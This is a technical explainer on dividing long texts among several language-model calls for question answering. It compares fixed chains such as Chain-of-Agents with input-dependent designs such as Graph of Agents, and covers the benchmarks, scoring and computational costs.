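# Fixed agent pipelines and input-dependent collaboration for long texts

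## Why long texts are divided among several agents

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply, and it can take in only a limited amount at a time. When a novel, a case file or a collection of articles is too long for one model to read reliably, a developer can cut it into pieces, give each piece to a separate call of the model, and have a last call write the answer from the notes of the others. Each such call, or series of calls, with its own instructions and its own share of the material, is an agent. (In research on long texts the word means no more than that; an agent need not browse the web or run programs.)

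The agents need a plan for who reads what, in which order, and whose notes go to whom. A developer can set one plan for all inputs or write a procedure that makes a new plan for each text and question. Both approaches lose information, though not always the same information.

### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A 300-word page is therefore roughly 400 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the instructions, question, text and model's answer all count toward it.

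Context windows have grown quickly. Google's *Long context* describes their growth from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, then 128,000, and then a million, or about eight novels of average length. Anthropic lists a million tokens for its current Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which the input may fill 922,000.

A model can accept a million tokens without using them well. *LongBench Pro* (2026) tested 46 models and found that the effective window, the length over which a model works reliably, was typically shorter than the advertised one. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models and found that a combined score was on average 24.3% lower over texts of up to a million tokens than over texts of up to 128,000, with drops for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 60.5%.

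The gap depends on the task as much as on the model. In the experiments in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude looked up drug-test results that each had a unique label, and its accuracy did not drop for facts in the middle of the text, even when its context window was 97.5% full. Looking up uniquely labeled facts is close to the easiest task a model can be given. Google acknowledges that its Gemini models are less accurate when they must find several pieces of information at once, and such requests are the main reason for using more than one agent on a text.

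### Three ways to handle a text that is too long

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, sort the possible responses into window extension, input reduction and multi-agent systems.

Window extension is the simplest method for the user, who sends the whole text and asks the question. Google recommends this direct approach for its own models. It has the drawbacks just described, and the model must also process the full text with every question, though storing the text between questions reduces this work.

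The usual form of input reduction is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The developer cuts the text into short passages and has a second, smaller model turn the question and each passage into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The system ranks the passages by their closeness to the question and gives the language model as many of the top ones as fit. Zhang and colleagues use passages of 300 words, or about 400 tokens. A window of 2,000 tokens has room for perhaps four of these beside the question, and the language model never receives the rest of the text.

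Dividing a long text among several agents lets the system use the whole text. The developer cuts it into chunks, each short enough for one agent. A worker agent reads one chunk together with the question and writes a summary, which serves as notes for answering the question more than as a general summary of the chunk. A manager agent writes the final answer from the workers' summaries. In a chain, each worker reads its chunk together with the previous worker's summary and updates that summary, and the manager receives the last version. Parallel workers read their chunks independently and send their summaries only to the manager.

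Dividing a text among agents also reduces computation. A model that reads *n* tokens at once has to relate each token to the others, so the computation grows with *n*². Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the agents read portions of *k* tokens, it grows only with *n* times *k*. For a text of 100,000 tokens and portions of 8,000, that is about one-twelfth of the computation.

The drawback is that the manager never reads the original text, so it misses any fact that no worker writes down or that one worker writes down and a later worker leaves out.

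### A question with two hops

*MuSiQue*, a collection of test questions by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), includes the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" To answer it from a text, a reader has to establish that the first President was Sam Nujoma, and then that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. Each of these steps is a hop, and a question that requires joining facts from different places is a multi-hop question. Nujoma, who links the two facts, is what Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call a bridge entity in *HotpotQA*.

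Suppose that the text is a long political history of southern Africa, cut into ten chunks. Chunk 2 has the sentence that makes Nujoma the first President of Namibia. Chunk 9 reports a great many changes of leadership in several countries, and one of its sentences has Pohamba succeeding Nujoma, with no mention of Namibia nearby. (A current model may well have the answer from its training. Suppose also that the agents go only by the text.)

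In a chain, worker 2 puts Nujoma into the summary. Workers 3 to 8 find nothing about the presidency, but each has to rewrite the summary to cover a new chunk within a length limit. Each rewrite may make the line about Nujoma vaguer or drop it. If the line is gone by the time worker 9 starts, that worker has a list of successions and no way to tell which one matters. This loss of early information as a chain repeatedly rewrites its summary is called forgetting.

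Parallel workers cannot lose information in this way, because none of them rewrites another's notes. Worker 2's report of Nujoma reaches the manager intact. But worker 9 has only the question and chunk 9. The question is about Namibia, and nothing in the chunk connects the two men it mentions with that country. Worker 9 may well leave out the sentence about them, and then the manager has the first President but no successor. This is context loss, in which a worker misses relevant material because it has not seen what other workers hold.

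Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they call it impossible for independent workers to answer the second hop while another worker holds the answer to the first. Worker 9 could report every succession in its chunk, and the manager could pick out the right one. But a worker that reports everything that might matter soon fills its summary, and with enough chunks the summaries fill the manager's window too.

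A chain can also suffer context loss if the facts come in the wrong order. If the sentence about Pohamba were in chunk 2 and the one about Nujoma in chunk 9, worker 2 would read about the succession before it could know that Nujoma was the man in question. It would lack the same context as the parallel worker did, and the chain could not return to chunk 2 after reaching chunk 9. A chain that reads from first page to last therefore works best when the text states the facts in the order the question needs them.

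RAG has trouble with the same sentence for a related reason. A passage on Namibia's first President closely resembles the question, but one saying that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma resembles it much less, so RAG may not retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues show such a case, in which RAG missed the passage containing the first of the two facts.

Some multi-hop questions are much easier for parallel workers. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first. The question names both men, so two workers can each report one birth date and the manager can compare them. Dependence between the facts hinders parallel workers much more than the number of facts does.

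### From fixed to input-dependent

The developer of such a system must make at least five decisions. Some can be made in advance, while others can depend on the input.

- The roles: whether all workers have the same instructions, or one agent splits the question into parts, say, and another checks facts.
- The number of agents.
- The grouping of the chunks: whether agents work on neighbouring pages together, or on pages that deal with the same subject.
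- The reading order.
- The path of the messages: whether a summary goes to the next worker, to the manager or to several agents.

In a fixed pipeline, the developer sets the roles, links and reading order before the system receives the input. In an input-dependent structure, a procedure computes the arrangement from the particular text and question. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Chain-of-Agents, by Zhang and colleagues, is a fixed pipeline because it always reads from left to right and every worker passes its summary to the next, but the number of workers depends on the length of the text.

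The workers in Chain-of-Agents also share one set of instructions for each kind of task, so any of them could replace any other. Only the manager has a different job. Chain-of-Agents is a fixed pipeline because its route is fixed, even though its workers don't specialize.

Joo, Ishida and colleagues (2025) built *Graph of Agents* as an alternative to the previous system, and it adapts more to the input. It groups chunks of similar meaning, and within each group it uses the question and the summary so far to pick the next chunk to read. In the Namibia example, if the summary already names Nujoma, the system could read the chunk about his succession sooner, wherever it appears in the text. The grouping, reading order and path of the messages therefore vary with the input, but the agents' roles are fixed, and the main experiments use four groups for every text. Because the two systems differ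 in several features, comparing their overall scores cannot show which feature makes one score higher.

### The question sets

Most of the comparisons use six sets of questions from *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark assembled from older collections and some new material. Three of the sets contain questions over many documents, all from Wikipedia.

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed paid workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity first and then use it to find the answer. Other questions compare two things, and some can be answered without connecting the paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The accompanying text mentions only one person known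 for a satirical novel, so a reader, or one of several agents working in parallel, could answer from the right chunk without finding out who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

Ho and colleagues generated the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA from templates and a database of facts. Questions that compare two people or things, such as Einstein and Lincoln, make up about 30% of the full collection. Most of the rest are bridge questions, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*.

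MuSiQue is the strictest of the three sets. Trivedi and colleagues built its questions of two to four hops by joining simple ones, and kept only combinations in which a trained model could not get a later step right without the answer to the earlier one. They call this property connected reasoning. More hops also give a model more chances to fail. If it gets each hop right 90% of the time, independently, it will get all four right about 66% of the time. MuSiQue should expose context loss more clearly than the other two sets.

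Bai and colleagues lengthened the material for all three by adding irrelevant Wikipedia articles up to a maximum length, then shuffled the articles. The random order matters for chains because dependent facts can appear out of sequence. If a question relies on two dependent facts in separate articles, the second fact comes before the first about half the time. With four facts, each depending on the one before, only one ordering in 24 puts them all in sequence.

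In the other three sets, each question is about a single document. The NarrativeQA questions are about the characters and plots of stories and film scripts. For Qasper, specialists in language processing wrote questions about research papers in their field. MultiFieldQA covers legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia entries and academic papers. Three doctoral students wrote its questions, and the evidence is placed fairly randomly in the text. MultiFieldQA has English and Chinese parts, and the figures below are for the English part.

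| Question set | Material | Average words (Bai and colleagues) | Average tokens (Joo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | many articles | 9,151 | 12,779 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | many articles | 4,887 | 7,096 |
| MuSiQue | many articles | 11,214 | 15,542 |
| NarrativeQA | one story or script | 18,409 | 29,776 |
| Qasper | one research paper | 3,619 | 4,921 |
| MultiFieldQA | one document | 4,559 | 6,888 |

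These texts are short by present standards. The longest that Joo and colleagues counted has 65,270 tokens, less than a tenth of what a current model accepts. To test division, researchers therefore limit each agent to a small window, often 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. With windows of 8,000, Zhang and colleagues needed on average 2.88 workers for a MuSiQue text and 1.12 for a Qasper paper. With so few workers, little information can be lost between them, and most Qasper papers need only one worker, so there is no collaboration. With windows of 2,000, an average MuSiQue text takes at least eight workers. NarrativeQA gives the longest chains, especially in the fuller version that Zhang and colleagues used, where texts averaged 71,787 words and needed about 12 workers each.

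The score for all six sets is F1, which measures the overlap in words between the given answer and the correct one. Precision (*P*) is the share of the words in the given answer that belong to the correct answer. Recall (*R*) is the share of the words in the correct answer that appear in the given one. Then

F1 = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

averaged over all questions. For the Namibia question, the answer "Hifikepunye Pohamba" scores 100 and "Sam Nujoma" scores 0. "Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded Sam Nujoma" is just as correct as the bare name, but only two of its five words count, so precision is 0.4, recall is 1 and the score is 57. Joo and colleagues instruct their models to output nothing but the answer, which keeps this effect down. It does not remove it, and a gap of a few points between two systems can come from wordier answers as well as from wrong ones.

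## Fixed pipelines: chains, parallel workers and led teams

Designers of later systems either kept the left-to-right reading of Chain-of-Agents or tried to replace it. Zhang and colleagues trained no model for it. How well it works depends on each agent's instructions and on what one agent passes to the next.

### Chain-of-Agents step by step

The system splits the text into sentences and adds them to a chunk one by one. When the next sentence would push the chunk over its budget, the system starts a new one. The budget is the window *k* minus the length of the question and the instructions. The procedure as printed leaves no room for the previous summary, so a developer has to subtract its length too. The system makes these cuts without regard to subject matter, so a chunk can begin with "he" when the man's name is at the end of the previous one.

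Each worker then writes a summary. If *q* is the question, *c*ᵢ is chunk number *i* and *S*ᵢ is the summary from worker *i*, then

*S*ᵢ = LLM(worker instructions, *S*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ, *q*),

where LLM stands for one call of the language model and *S*₀ is empty. The prompt contains the chunk, then the previous summary, then the question. It ends with an instruction to write a new summary that covers both texts and includes the evidence for answering the question. After the last of *l* chunks, the manager writes the answer:

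answer = LLM(manager instructions, *S*ₗ, *q*).

The manager receives only the last summary. When Zhang and colleagues gave it every summary, the answers got worse because the summaries contradicted one another. Removing the manager and letting the last worker answer lowered the score on MuSiQue from 37.09 to 26.79.

In a blog post on the system, Zhang and colleagues use the two-hop question "Who is the grandchild of A?", which has the same structure as the one about Namibia.

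| Chunk | Relevant fact in the chunk | Summary passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's spouse is D | A's spouse is D |
| 2 | A's child is B | A's child is B |
| 3 | none | A's child is B |
| 4 | B's child is C | A's child is B and B's child is C, so A's grandchild is C |

Worker 1 has no way to determine which facts about A will matter, so it records the only one available. Worker 2 drops the spouse, which is harmless here, but a chain loses useful facts in the same way. Worker 3 only has to copy. If chunks 2 and 4 were swapped, the chain would probably miss B's child, just as it would miss Pohamba if his sentence came first.

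Real summaries are wordier. One HotpotQA question asks for the main destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. The first worker wrote a short biography that named three missions, Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses. The second repeated most of it and added his awards. The third found that Ulysses had explored the polar regions of the Sun, and the manager correctly answered "Sun". RAG answered "Mars". The chain succeeded because the first two workers kept the list of missions before it was clear which one mattered. Zhang and colleagues observed that the first worker usually covers the most topics and the last usually narrows them down to a single answer.

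A chain can also fail completely if a summary includes a phrase such as "not mentioned". The next worker tends to repeat the phrase and add nothing, as do the workers after it, until the manager also answers "not mentioned". Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse and suggest running the chain again, deleting such phrases between workers, or telling the workers to ignore them.

They also tried to measure how much information a chain loses. For each question, they scored every summary as if it were an answer and subtracted the final answer's score from the best of these, counting a negative result as zero. The average loss ranged from 0.91 points on a set of meeting transcripts to 3.92 on Qasper, which they judged negligible. But this method misses most forgetting. If a worker drops Nujoma before the chain reaches chunk 9, no summary contains the right answer and the measured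 loss is zero. A long summary that does contain the answer also gets a low F1 score, so losing the answer afterwards adds little to the measured loss. Most Qasper papers need only one worker, so the loss there probably occurs mainly between the worker and the manager rather than along the chain.

### What a chain costs

The claim that a chain is cheaper rests on a count of attention operations, the comparisons a model makes between each token and the tokens before it. Token number 1 takes one operation, token number 2 takes two, and so on. Reading *n* tokens in one call therefore takes

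1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

operations, which is roughly *n*²/2. A chain makes about *n*/*k* calls of *k* tokens each, and each call takes *k*(*k* + 1)/2 operations, so the total is roughly *nk*/2.

The saving applies only to reading. Suppose each response has *r* tokens. In a single call, each response token attends to about *n* tokens, for a total of *nr*. In a chain, each attends to only about *k* tokens, but *n*/*k* workers each write a response, so the total is again *nr*. Dividing the text also doesn't reduce the work a model does on each token regardless of the text's length, which is substantial.

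A chain can need less computation and still take longer, because its calls have to wait for each other. Worker 5 needs the summary from worker 4, which needs the one from worker 3. When Zhang and colleagues timed a small model, Llama 3 8B, on HotpotQA, the chain took 3.10 seconds per question and a single call took 1.33. (The single call had an easier job, since it read only as much of the text as fitted into 8,000 tokens.)

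Part of the wait is avoidable because the workers can all read their chunks at the same time. A model processes its prompt from beginning to end, and in these prompts the chunk comes before the summary, so only the writing has to go in order. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this would cut the running time by 57%, to 1.32 seconds. They calculated this from the time the model needed to write a single token and did not build such a system. The workers in this test wrote only about 38 tokens per question in all. With a dozen workers and summaries of several hundred tokens, writing would take up much more of the time.

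### Parallel workers with a vote or a filter

Parallel workers don't have to wait for each other. Zhang and colleagues built two parallel systems to compare with their chain, using the same chunks and similar instructions.

In Merge, each worker answers the question from its own chunk, and the most common answer wins. This suits questions that many chunks can answer. When only one chunk contains the answer, the right answer gets one vote and loses if two other workers make the same wrong guess. On the Namibia question, the right answer might not get even one vote, since no single chunk has both facts.

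In the other, called Hierarchical, each worker first judges whether its chunk contains anything useful. If so, it sends the manager a summary, and otherwise it sends nothing. The manager answers from all the summaries. This filter keeps the manager's window from filling up, but if worker 9 judges its chunk useless, the manager gets nothing from that chunk.

The chain outscored both systems on all eight sets of tasks, but those systems were simple. Neither lets the manager ask a worker a follow-up question, which is the obvious remedy for the problem with worker 9.

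### LongAgent

*LONGAGENT* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024) gave the manager that ability. Its manager, called the leader, directs a team of members, each with one chunk of the text. The leader splits the user's question into simpler ones and sends the first to every member. After each round of replies, it chooses whether to ask the members something new, resolve a conflict between their answers, or give the final answer.

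To answer the question about A's grandchild, the leader would first ask who A's child is. The member with chunk 2 would reply that it is B, and the others that they don't know. The leader would then ask who B's child is, and the member with chunk 4 would reply that it is C. The order of the chunks makes no difference, because every member gets every question, and no member has to guess what might matter later. But every member has to reread its chunk in each round, and the leader has to split the question correctly.

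With dozens of members, some are also likely to invent an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that a member usually answers correctly if its chunk contains the answer, but often makes something up if it doesn't. Their system uses this difference to resolve conflicts. It groups the members by answer, takes one member from each of two groups, joins their chunks and asks the question again. It then discards the group whose answer the joint reading doesn't support.

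In one of their examples, the question is where a scholar named Sander published an article on racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-one members answered "the Wall Street Journal", one answered "The Wall Street Journal", which counted as a separate group because of the capital T, and one answered "the Yale Law Journal". When the system paired that last member with one from each of the other groups, both pairs answered "Yale Law Journal", and so did the leader. A majority vote would have chosen the Wall Street Journal. In an experiment with and without this procedure, sharing chunks raised accuracy by an average of 18.9 percentage points.

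LongAgent lies between a fixed pipeline and an input-dependent structure. Its roles and its division of the text are fixed, but the leader's questions, the number of rounds and the pairs that share chunks depend on the input.

Its results come from an earlier generation of models. Zhao and colleagues built the team from Llama 2 7B, a small model with a window of 4,000 tokens. They trained the leader on example dialogues written by GPT-4 and trained the members to report when their chunk had no answer. They compared the team with GPT-4 Turbo, which could accept 128,000 tokens. On texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the team averaged 81.53% accuracy on questions about one document, against 62.00% for GPT-4 Turbo. On questions that needed two documents, the lead was smaller, at 55.33% against 50.37%. In the version published that November, Zhao and colleagues reported smaller leads of 16.42 and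 1.63 points.

So the team had almost no advantage on multi-hop questions, where a leader should help most. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the leader, because a model as small as Llama 2 7B often failed to split a complex question properly. A stronger model should split questions better, but the design still gives the hardest reasoning to an agent that has not read the text.

### A structured memory: COSMIR

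Other researchers kept the chain but changed what its workers pass on. In *COSMIR*, a system from Microsoft, Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues (2025) began by examining where Chain-of-Agents summaries go wrong. One of their examples uses a novel that is recognizably *Great Expectations* with the names changed. The question is where the hero, Kiara, first met Carter, his future roommate. Early in the book, Kiara fights a pale young gentleman in a garden, but the reader learns only much later that this was Carter.

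In one run, the first worker left the fight out of its summary. In another, the first worker included it, but the second dropped it while keeping the convict, the blacksmith and the hero's unhappy apprenticeship. The fight looks minor until the name Carter turns up, and by then it is no longer in the summary.

COSMIR replaces the free-form summary with a memory that has separate parts for open questions, facts gathered from the text, facts inferred from these, and the final answer. First, a planner agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones. Some are deliberately broad, such as one about all of Kiara's encounters before he shared rooms with Carter, so that workers will collect facts whose use is not yet clear. The workers then read the chunks in order. For each chunk, a worker extracts relevant facts, infers what follows from the facts so far, and refines the list of open questions.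 The manager then uses the memory to answer the user's question.

Gupta and colleagues compared this with Chain-of-Agents on novels and film scripts, using chunks of 64,000 tokens and up to 8,000 tokens of summary or memory. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, much as F1 does.

| Model | Questions on novels: chain | Questions on novels: COSMIR | NarrativeQA, longest texts: chain | NarrativeQA, longest texts: COSMIR |
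|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.62 | 50.74 | 35.27 | 37.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40.47 | 43.56 | 29.17 | 31.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.12 | 40.76 | 29.53 | 31.14 |

The gains are consistent but modest, between 1.6 and 3.1 points, and COSMIR makes three times as many model calls. The comparison also changes several things at once, so the improvement could come from the planner, the division into steps, the extra calls or the structured memory.

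Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that the form of the memory matters less than how well the workers read the text. When they used the weaker Qwen3-14B for the extraction step and GPT-4.1 for everything else, the score on novels fell from 50.74 to 42.81, close to the 40.76 that Qwen3-14B reached on its own. Later steps cannot recover a fact that a worker misses when it reads its chunk.

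COSMIR can still lose information. When the gathered facts exceed their limit, it deletes the oldest, which are also the ones a chain is most likely to lose. An early fact is safer once a worker has used it in an inference, because that limit does not apply to inferred facts.

### A trained memory: MemAgent

An untrained worker has to guess what will be useful later. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains a model to guess better. In its chain, the model reads only 5,000 tokens at a time, along with a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and overwrites that memory at each step. At the end, it answers using only the question and the memory.

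They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts at the whole chain. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong, and its advantage is this reward minus the average of the 16. Training applies the same advantage to every memory update in the attempt. Nobody has to mark which facts the model should have kept, but a sensible update in a failed attempt counts against the model as much as the mistake that caused the failure.

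Yu and colleagues trained their models on texts of up to 60,000 tokens and tested them on HotpotQA questions hidden among as many as 6,400 Wikipedia articles. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 80.47% at 7,000 tokens and 71.09% at 3.5 million, which requires about 700 rewrites of the memory. In a separate test, they put some of the key facts at the very beginning and the rest at the very end of the text, and accuracy did not fall. Both results are strong evidence that long chains do not inevitably lose information.

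Most of this is due to the training. Without it, the same chain still beat the underlying model on the very long texts, but its accuracy dropped steeply as length increased. On the shorter LongBench texts, the untrained chain improved little or not at all on the underlying model. With training, the chain averaged 51.0% over five LongBench question sets, compared with 42.0% for the underlying model reading directly.

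RAG did surprisingly well on the hidden HotpotQA questions. When Yu and colleagues gave the untrained 14-billion-parameter model the eight articles most similar to the question, it scored within five points of MemAgent up to 448,000 tokens, and slightly higher at 224,000. MemAgent had a clearer lead at 3.5 million tokens, 71.09% against 64.84%. The test therefore shows that a trained chain can retain facts across very long texts, but it is weaker evidence that a chain is the best way to find them.

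In one of the failures that Yu and colleagues document, the model had to find where the former employer of a singer, Sachin Warrier, has its headquarters. It filled its memory early with the headquarters of pizza chains and other irrelevant companies. When it reached the right company, Tata Consultancy Services in Mumbai, it added the entry at the end of a full memory, and the length limit cut off the location. Much later it read that Warrier had worked for Tata, and it answered Faridabad, a city from an unrelated entry.

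Another question asks for the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. The model first read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but treated this as irrelevant and did not record it. Some 70 chunks later, it read that Doyle-Murray was the guest star. This is the same problem as in the swapped-chunks example, and training on final answers does not solve it. A model can learn to record more facts in case they are needed later, but it cannot fit them all in 1,024 tokens.

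### Reading the text again: MemReread

*Realize What Matters* (2026) lists the single pass as one of MemAgent's limitations, because the model cannot return to earlier text as its understanding changes. To get around this, ReMemR1 lets the model search its earlier memories. This helps with facts the model recorded and later overwrote, such as Tata's headquarters, but not with Doyle-Murray's brother, whom it never recorded.

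*MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) has the model reread the text itself. The model first reads the whole text once, as MemAgent does, and checks whether its memory is enough to answer the question. If something is missing, it writes a more specific question and reads the text from the beginning with that question in mind. It adds the new question and its answer to the main memory, discards the other notes from that pass and checks again, up to a limit of three rereadings. For example, after a first pass that identified Doyle-Murray as the guest star, the model could write the question "Who is his younger brother?" and find the sentence it had ignored.

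On 2WikiMultihopQA questions, with texts of 8,000 to a million tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.4% accuracy with MemReread, 46.3% with ReMemR1 and 44.6% with MemAgent. MemReread led MemAgent by 2.3 points at 8,000 tokens, where the text is split into only two chunks, and by 25 points at 64,000 tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained much less, averaging 30.3% against 25.8%. This may be the same problem that LongAgent's small leader had, since both models have to generate the next question.

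Each rereading covers the full text, so three of them make the reading about four times as long. Ji and colleagues therefore reward the model during training for using fewer passes when it answers correctly. They also offer a faster version that rereads only the chunks that share the most keywords with the new question, in their original order. It averaged 53.1%, still well above MemAgent. Neither version is a purely fixed pipeline, because the number of passes depends on the text and the question, as does the choice of chunks in the faster version.

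## Input-dependent structures: choosing groups and reading order for each text

If a chain reads the facts in an awkward order, it can recover only by rereading the text, as MemReread does. Graph of Agents instead chooses a better order at the start for each question. It also replaces the one long chain with several short ones, so an early fact is rewritten fewer times and is less likely to be lost. Chow-Liu ordering, a more recent method, keeps the single chain and changes only the order. Both methods depend on embeddings to judge which chunks belong together. Embeddings take little compute, but they are a fairly crude guide.

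### Graph of Agents step by step

Joo and colleagues cut the text much as Chain-of-Agents does, adding whole paragraphs to a chunk until it is full. The embedding model BGE-M3 then turns each chunk into a vector, and the clustering algorithm *k*-medoids sorts the chunks into *k* groups. It picks *k* chunks as centres, assigns every other chunk to the nearest centre, and keeps changing the centres as long as this reduces the distance between the chunks and their centres.

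Each group becomes a chain of its own. It starts with an empty summary, and the system picks the next chunk by trial. It joins the current summary *z* to each unread chunk *c* in the group, embeds the joined text, and takes the chunk with the highest value of

cos(emb(*z* + *c*), emb(*q*)).

Here *q* is the question, emb is the embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A worker reads the chosen chunk and the summary, then writes a new summary. The system compares the remaining chunks again and repeats the process until the group has none left. The manager then receives the last summary from every group, each under a numbered heading, and writes the answer.

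Unlike RAG, Graph of Agents discards no chunks and assigns each one to a worker. It uses similarity only to group chunks into chains and set their reading order. The groups depend only on the text, so a developer could compute them once and reuse them for every question about that text. The order depends on the question and on what the workers write, so the system has to determine it while reading.

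Joo and colleagues call this arrangement a linear forest, meaning several separate paths with no branches and no links between them. A worker therefore never receives a summary from another group. Grouping the chunks by similarity limits how much useful context a worker misses, if that context is mostly in chunks on the same subject.

That is not always true. In the ten-chunk history of southern Africa, Nujoma appears in chunk 2 and his successor in chunk 9. If both chunks are in the same group, the system will probably start with chunk 2 or another chunk about the Namibian presidency. The worker that later reads chunk 9 then has Nujoma's name in its summary, and this would work equally well if the two chunks appeared in reverse order in the text. But chunk 9 covers changes of leadership in several countries, so the clustering may group it with chunks on Zambian or Angolan politics. Its worker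 would then have no mention of Nujoma, and context loss would be as likely as with parallel workers. The system can't correct for this, because the grouping ignores the question.

The order within a group also involves a tradeoff. Starting with the chunk closest to the question gives later workers the context they need, but the most relevant material is then rewritten the most times. In a group of eight, seven more workers summarize what the first one wrote, and each could lose some of it.

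### Eight steps instead of 32

Suppose a text of 256,000 tokens is split into 32 chunks of 8,000 tokens each. A single chain needs 32 worker calls, one after another. Graph of Agents with four equal groups also needs 32, but it can run four at a time, so they take eight steps. The manager's call brings the total to nine steps, compared with 33 for the chain. If each call takes two seconds, the answer arrives after 18 seconds instead of 66.

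Grouping also reduces the number of rewrites in which early information can be forgotten. In the single chain, 31 later workers rewrite the notes on the first chunk, compared with seven in a group of eight.

Choosing the order takes some additional work. A group of eight requires eight comparisons for the first choice, seven for the second, and so on, for a total of 36, or 144 across the four groups. The embedding model is small and can process the candidates for one step together, but each worker still has to wait for the result.

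Eight steps is also the best case, because the clustering doesn't aim for equal groups and the largest group determines how many calls must run in sequence. If the groups have 20, 6, 4 and 2 chunks, that number is 20. The hardware must also be able to run several calls at once. Joo and colleagues argue for the speed advantage from the structure alone and report no timings.

*PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) timed a related system, whose agents read all the chunks of a text at once. On texts of 896,000 tokens, this system took 78 seconds per question, while MemAgent's chain took 876. When the server handled 16 questions at a time, the figures were 59 and 102 seconds, so the advantage shrank from elevenfold to 1.7 times. This is probably because the server could use the capacity that one chain leaves idle to run chains for other questions. Graph of Agents should likewise save the most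 time for a single user with plenty of hardware.

Splitting the chain also lets the manager receive more notes, regardless of reading order. With a 2,000-token window, Joo and colleagues limit each worker's summary to 256 tokens, both in Graph of Agents and in their version of Chain-of-Agents. The manager of the chain therefore receives at most 256 tokens of notes, while the manager in Graph of Agents receives up to 1,024 from four groups. Some of the benefit of four groups may come from this higher limit.

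Most of the texts they used are also much shorter than the one in this example. With 2,000-token windows, a typical MuSiQue text gives each group two or three chunks. With 8,000-token windows, even the longest text in the three sets with many articles, at 16,335 tokens, makes about three chunks, too few to fill four groups. If each chunk has its own group, there is no reading order to choose, and the system is effectively a set of workers running in parallel.

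### The argument for closeness to the question

Joo and colleagues present their system as the result of a derivation, in contrast to earlier designs that they consider heuristic. They treat the whole arrangement of workers as a compressor, which turns a text *X* into notes *g*(*X*) short enough for the manager. A good compressor lets the manager give a high probability to the correct answer *Y* when it has the notes and the question *Q*. The quantity to maximize is the average log-probability,

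E[log *P*(*Y* | *g*(*X*), *Q*)],

where *P* is the manager's probability and E is the average over texts, questions and answers.

Now suppose that the manager makes the best possible use of its notes, so that its probabilities match the true ones. The average log-probability then equals

*I*(*Y*; *g*(*X*), *Q*) − *H*(*Y*).

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy, or initial uncertainty about the answer. *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which the notes and the question together reduce that uncertainty. If four answers are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Notes that rule out two of them provide 1 bit of information, and notes that identify the answer provide 2. No compressor can change *H*(*Y*), so the best compressor preserves the most information about the answer.

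This part is sound, and Joo and colleagues also extend it to imperfect managers. A compressor that preserves more information still does better if its advantage is larger than the manager's average error. The size of that error is unknown for real models.

The system can't calculate this information without the answer, so Joo and colleagues replace it with *I*(*Q*; *g*(*X*)), the information that the notes carry about the question. They reason that a text that fits a question well probably also contains what is needed to answer it.

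#### Evidence from reordered documents

They take their support from Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, applies to a single question *q* and a single text *c*:

PMI(*q*, *c*) = log [*p*(*q* | *c*) / *p*(*q*)].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a text and a question measures how much more probable a language model rates the question when the text comes before it. Averaging the PMI over all pairs gives the mutual information. Liu and colleagues proposed that the PMI rises linearly with the log-odds of the correct answer, log [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

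To test this, the experiment changed only the order of the retrieved documents, keeping the question and the documents the same. One set of factual questions had exactly one document marked as containing the answer. On this set, the highest-PMI order was compared with the lowest-PMI order, using six models and lists of 10, 20 and 30 documents. The high-PMI order was more accurate in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by as much as 5.1 percentage points, and was 0.8 points worse in the other. On questions that call for longer explanations, it did better in 24 of 30 comparisons, and no gap exceeded 1.5 points. Higher PMI does seem to be connected with better answers, but the difference is often small.

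Joo and colleagues then apply it to compressed text. Liu and colleagues assumed that the documents contained the answer, and reordering them doesn't remove it. Because a compressor might remove the answer, closeness to the question is no longer a reliable guide.

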